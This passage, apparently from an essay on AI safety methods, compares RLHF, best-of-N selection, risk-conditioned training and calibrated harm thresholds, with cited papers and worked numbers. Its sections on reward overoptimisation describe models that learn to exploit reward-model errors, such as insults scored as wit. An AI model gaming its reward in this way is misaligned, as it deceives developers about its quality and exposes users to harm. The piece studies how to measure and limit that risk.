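The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent, so the comparisons don't set a zero point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) points out that such a model can rank responses but can't determine whether any of them is acceptable.

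The missing constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose people prefer A to B, and C to D, 73 per cent of the time:

| Output | Human rating r | A reward that fits the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, A | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, B | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, C | 0.8 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, D | 0.9 | 0 |

These rewards predict the preferences perfectly, but the vile C gets the same reward as the harmless A. If an operator flips the sign and uses the reward as a machine score, any threshold that releases A also releases C. A real reward model would probably score C lower, because it has learned from many other prompts what abuse looks like, but its training objective doesn't require the lower score.

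The difference between two responses' rewards measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much more harmful the other is. If nearly everyone prefers a polite reply to a slightly curt one, the rewards for those two replies can differ as much as the rewards for a polite reply and a threat.

Preferences also combine judgments of several qualities. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that developers generally train a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous. A rater who prefers a clear answer to a vague refusal may then raise the reward for the more harmful response.

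*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model on an absolute score for each output instead of on preference pairs. If those scores were human harm ratings, their scale would be meaningful, but the trained model could still learn to exploit errors in the predictor of those ratings.

### Reward minus divergence

RLHF usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. This produces a reference model, π_ref. The developers then adjust the weights to get a model π that maximises

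average reward − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. The constant κ, which most papers call β, sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, optimizing for the reward tends to make the responses worse.

If training worked perfectly, the probability of each response would be

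π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, including any reward it got by mistake.

Suppose 90 per cent of the reference model's responses are plain, 9 per cent are polished, and 1 per cent are subtle insults that the reward model scores as wit. The three kinds of response receive rewards of 1, 2 and 5, and people rate their harm as 0, 0 and 0.9.

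| Model | Mean reward | Share of insults | Mean human-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.13 | 1% | 0.009 |
| RLHF, κ = 3 | 1.26 | 3.6% | 0.032 |
| RLHF, κ = 1 | 2.44 | 32% | 0.29 |

The reward more than doubles while harm rises more than thirtyfold. Most reward models score obvious insults correctly, so RLHF normally reduces harm at first. The danger grows as optimisation continues, because the responses it reinforces most are increasingly those whose rewards are too high.

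### How far can optimisation go?

This problem is called *reward overoptimisation*. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the true reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation shows a similar decline at high divergence, although it trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

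Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Their upper bound on the gain in true reward is

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the bound and risks overoptimisation.

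The bound rises slowly with more data. If pM is 300, the bound is 3.6σ once K is large enough. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 4.2σ, a gain of 17 per cent.

The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preferences. The predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. A developer can use this result to decide how hard to optimise, but an operator can't use it to work out how much harm remains, because the law describes average reward and even the "true" reward in these tests came from a machine.

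### Choosing the best response is not certifying it

*Best-of-N* selection uses a reward model without retraining the language model. The system generates N responses and releases the one with the highest reward. This method can also be overoptimised. In the insult example, the system releases an insult for 1 per cent of prompts with a single response, 3.9 per cent with best-of-4 and 14.9 per cent with best-of-16. The 2026 survey describes a result showing that initial improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

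A further problem is that some response always wins, even if all N are bad. Rho and Lee therefore let raters reject every response they see. They fix the reward of this "outside option" at zero, so that

u(x, y) = log( P(choose y) / P(reject all) ).

A positive reward now means that people would choose the response over no response, whereas zero has no such significance in Bradley-Terry rewards. The standard for an acceptable response still varies between prompts, since people may accept a small error in a story but not in a medical answer.

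Even with a meaningful zero, the chance of accepting a bad response rises with N. If a prompt has no acceptable responses and each response has a 5 per cent chance of a positive reward, best-of-32 will accept one 81 per cent of the time.

Rho and Lee counter this by raising the cutoff as N grows. They collect rewards for prompts on which the model rarely does well, then choose the cutoff so that the best of N responses passes as often as a single response passes a cutoff of zero. Suppose 4 per cent of responses to these prompts have positive rewards. The best of 32 would have a positive reward 73 per cent of the time. To bring its pass rate down to 4 per cent, the cutoff must rise until only about 0.13 per cent of single responses pass. The system generates responses in batches and stops as soon as one passes the cutoff.

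They tested this on film reviews written by a 270-million-parameter model, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters:

| Method | Unacceptable outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 104 | not given |
| Best-of-32 | 210 | 88.0% |
| Up to two batches of 16, raised cutoff | 63 | 94.3% |

The cutoff reduced false acceptances by 70 per cent, partly because it accepted fewer outputs overall. The table's figures imply that best-of-32 accepted about 1,540 good outputs and the stricter method about 1,040, a third fewer. Both counts exceed the 1,000 test prompts the paper describes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the counts themselves. A version with the cutoff set to zero, which stops at the first batch with an acceptable-looking response, was 22 per cent faster than ordinary best-of-N.

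The raised cutoff has no guarantee because Rho and Lee calculate it from the reward model's own scores, without checking any responses against ratings. It keeps the pass rate steady on difficult prompts, but it can't detect a kind of response that the reward model always overrates.

An operator can fix this by having people rate only the winners. For each calibration prompt, the system generates N responses, and people rate the one with the highest reward. In deployment, the system releases the winner if its machine score is below λ and abstains otherwise. Changing λ doesn't change which response wins, so the loss is monotone in λ, and all the methods for one output per prompt apply.

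This takes one rating per prompt instead of one per candidate, and it avoids the caution of calibrating on the worst candidate. But the operator has to generate all N responses every time and can't release a different one. With the insults, the mean rated harm would be 0.13 for best-of-16. The insults have the highest rewards, so a stricter cutoff would block them last. Under a limit of 0.05, the operator would have to refuse everything or choose a smaller N.

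### Training for the worst outputs

Standard RLHF maximises average reward, so many good responses can make up for a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF*, introduced in 2023, trains a separate *cost model* on judgements of which response is more harmful, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the mean cost below a limit. The mean can stay below that limit even when a few responses are very harmful, and several later methods try to reduce the highest costs directly.

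Quantile-Guided Alignment, the method in *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), lets developers specify an improvement at any quantile of one reward or several at once. It enforces these requirements by adding terms to the reward. In tests on conversation and code, it improved the chosen tails while maintaining overall performance. Like a VaR limit, though, a requirement on one quantile doesn't limit how bad the responses beyond it can be.

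Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of the new model's costs with the reference model's. Ideally, each quantile would be no higher than the reference model's. This is hard to enforce, so the method adds up the improvements at the quantiles where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a set amount.

That replacement ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's responses all have a cost of 0.3, while 90% of the new model's have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 1. The average improvement is 0.27, which would satisfy a requirement of 0.2 even though the worst cost has more than tripled. If the developers put all the weight on the worst 10%, the improvement is zero and the model fails, so the choice of weights can determine whether a model passes. In the developers' tests, the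 method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark of harmful requests from outside the training data, and was about as helpful.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model whose caution the operator can adjust after training. The operator chooses what share of responses to focus on, such as the worst 20 per cent (CVaR_0.8). A small network turns this share into weights for five sets of extra parameters. During training, the method varies the share and maximises the average reward of the responses in it, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

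The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model from 2023. On the toxicity task, the averages over five runs were:

| Model | Toxicity, worst 20% of responses | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| No training, risk level stated in the prompt | 0.390 | 0.280 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| One adjustable model | 0.105 | 0.083 |

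Training on nearly all responses made the model much less toxic in general, but its worst responses were still toxic. Training on the worst tenth reduced toxicity in those responses by nearly two-thirds more. The adjustable model did as well as one trained for the worst responses, although it was not trained at either of these two risk levels.

These scores came from the same automatic models that the training optimized for. As a check, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B compare the responses for safety. On harmful requests, it never rated the untrained model's response safer than the adjustable model's. It rated models trained separately for each risk level safer than the adjustable model in 53 to 56 per cent of comparisons, so using one model for every level lost little. They acknowledge the lack of human evaluation.

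The method's CVaR also differs from the one that Chen and colleagues limit. The method computes CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then averages the results, whereas Chen and colleagues compute it across prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten always gets a response rated 1 and the others always get responses rated 0. The method's CVaR is then 0.1 at every level, so tail-focused training gives the dangerous prompts no extra weight. CVaR_0.9 across prompts is 1. An operator who worries about particular kinds of prompts needs the measure taken across prompts.

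### What the theory of RLHF guarantees

Most theoretical guarantees for RLHF put an upper bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve it.

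They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the training prompts cover the relevant features well enough, and that the true reward of each response is available during training. The last assumption removes the main difficulty discussed above, because there is no learned reward model to exploit.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) summarises how the rates for training on a fixed dataset of preferences improved from 1/√n to 1/n. The faster rate at first required data that covered the responses of every possible model, but later required only those of a single suitable model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that if developers can keep collecting feedback, the total shortfall over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T. The proof assumes that the true reward is among a known set of candidates.

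A small shortfall in regularised reward doesn't imply little harm. If the model with the highest regularised reward has a mean harm of 0.2, a trained model that comes very close to that reward may also have a mean harm of 0.2. These theorems show that RLHF can learn to optimise its objective efficiently, but an operator needs to know what happens to r.

HC-RLHF, a method from a 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, comes closer to the guarantee of a calibrated threshold. It trains a model to keep a pessimistic estimate of its mean cost below a limit, then releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the mean cost, computed on held-out prompts, is within that limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", a form of abstention that applies to the whole model. The chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, provided future prompts come from the same population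 and the average cost in the test sample follows a normal distribution. If the costs have known upper and lower bounds, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption.

With δ = 0.1, none of the models from 30 small training runs broke the limit. If the runs had been independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5 per cent. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. In another experiment, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the test, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran each setting only once.

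HC-RLHF's certificate covers the cost model's scores, which have no natural zero. The original Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out and uses only Bradley-Terry comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would not change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it could turn a pass into a failure.

People could rate the responses in the held-out test instead. With 4,000 yes/no ratings and a 1 per cent limit on harmful responses, a model would pass an exact binomial test with δ = 0.05 if people rated at most 29 responses harmful. The certificate would then cover harm as people rate it, regardless of how the developers had trained the model.

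| Method | What the guarantee limits | Where it applies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with an upper confidence bound | Mean or tail harm as people rate it | Future prompts as a whole, for at least 1 − δ of calibration sets | Future prompts resemble the sample |
| HC-RLHF | Mean cost-model score | Future prompts as a whole, for at least 1 − δ of training runs | The same, plus near-normal averages or bounded costs |
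| RLHF learning theory | Shortfall from the best achievable reward | Average over prompts | The true reward has the assumed form and the data cover the relevant responses |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Shortfall from the best achievable tail reward | Risk levels between those used in training | Training nearly succeeds at the trained levels, and results change smoothly between them |
| Best-of-N, with or without Rho and Lee's cutoff | Nothing | Nowhere | None |

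Only the first row limits human-rated harm, and none of these guarantees protects a particular user or a small group.

### What each method costs

| Item | Calibrated threshold | Best-of-N | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Harm ratings for calibration outputs | Comparisons for the reward model | Comparisons for the reward model, often example responses too |
| Training | None for the language model | Reward model | Reward model and language model |
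| Extra generations per answer | None if the system abstains, otherwise retries | N − 1 | None |
| Added delay | Scoring, plus any retries | Scoring, plus waiting for the slowest response | None |
| A stricter limit on harm | A new cutoff from the same ratings | No limit to change | Usually more training |
| A new language model | New outputs and ratings | Possibly a new reward model | More training |

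The threshold requires little computing but sometimes many labels. At the size of their experiment, Chen and colleagues' design could need 192,000 human ratings, not far below the 300,000 machine-made comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. If each rating costs 20 cents, they would cost $38,400, while rating one output for each of 1,000 prompts would cost $200.

The time and memory needed for training depend heavily on the size of the model. Liu and colleagues report that 1,000 training updates for their 70-million-parameter model took about 1.3 hours and 13 gigabytes of graphics memory for one fixed risk level. Their adjustable version took 1.4 hours and 15 gigabytes, while training five separate fixed-risk models would take about 6.5 hours. Proximal policy optimisation, a common RLHF algorithm, has to keep four models in memory at once: the model being trained, the reference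 model, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts rewards. Doing this for a large commercial model takes far more hardware.

A rough break-even calculation shows when training is worth its price. Suppose a training run costs $50,000 and would remove the need for two extra generations per answer, at $0.001 each. The run pays for itself after

$50,000 / (2 × $0.001) = 25 million answers.

A service that gives a million answers a day would reach the break-even point in 25 days, while one that gives 10,000 a day would need almost seven years. If difficult prompts mean the system needs 5.6 draws per answer, as in the earlier example without a cap, the break-even point falls to about 11 million answers. A company that replaces its model every six months has to recover the cost within that time.

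The delay these methods add may matter more than the extra expense. Generating candidates one at a time until one passes uses fewer generations but makes some users wait several times as long. Generating them all at once avoids most of the wait, but the operator pays for every candidate even if the first would have passed. Either way, a system that scores finished answers can't show users the words as the model writes them. Once training ends, RLHF adds no delay or expense per answer, and users can see the words as they are written.

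This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the result. A model trained with RLHF may still exceed the limit, so an operator who wants a certificate has to pay for human ratings either way.

### When there is nothing good to select

Selection is limited to the answers the model generates. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and none of 32 candidate answers mentions a dangerous interaction. A filter can choose the least harmful answer, abstain or pass the question to another model, but it can't add the warning.

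Training can make a rare response common. If the model gives the right warning once in a million responses, a sample of 32 responses will include it about 0.003 per cent of the time. Under the formula for ideal RLHF, training would raise the warning's probability to one-half if all other responses had the same reward and the warning's reward were 13.8κ higher. Best-of-N would need roughly 700,000 responses per question to return the warning half the time.

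The formula also shows that RLHF can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model, whatever its reward. Very rare responses may never come up during training, so the model can't learn directly that they are good. Developers can get around this by adding human-written examples at the supervised stage, or by training on similar questions where good answers are easier to find. The model can't learn anything from a threshold, which is applied without retraining.

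### Using both

Training and calibration work well together. Training lowers the harm in the unfiltered outputs, so fewer refusals are needed to meet a limit. If mean harm falls from 0.24 to 0.12, the minimum refusal rate needed to keep mean harm among answers within 0.10 falls from 15.6 to 2.2 per cent. A threshold calibrated on human ratings of the trained model's outputs then limits the remaining harm, and a reward model can supply the machine score.

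It is better to filter with a different score from the one the developers used in training. Suppose 5 per cent of outputs are harmful and the training score detects four-fifths of them. Training against that score might remove all the harmful outputs it detects, leaving 1 per cent. A filter using the same score would catch none of those. A different score that detected four-fifths of the remaining harmful outputs would reduce them to 0.2 per cent.

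For the same reason, a cutoff set before training may be unsafe afterwards, even if the new model is less harmful overall. Suppose 5 per cent of the old model's outputs were harmful, but only 1 per cent were harmful and scored below the cutoff. If training reduces the total to 2 per cent but all the harmful outputs now score below the cutoff, the share that reaches users doubles.

The operator therefore has to recalibrate after each round of training. The operator can still use the old ratings to train the next reward model, as long as the new calibration uses prompts that were not used in that training.
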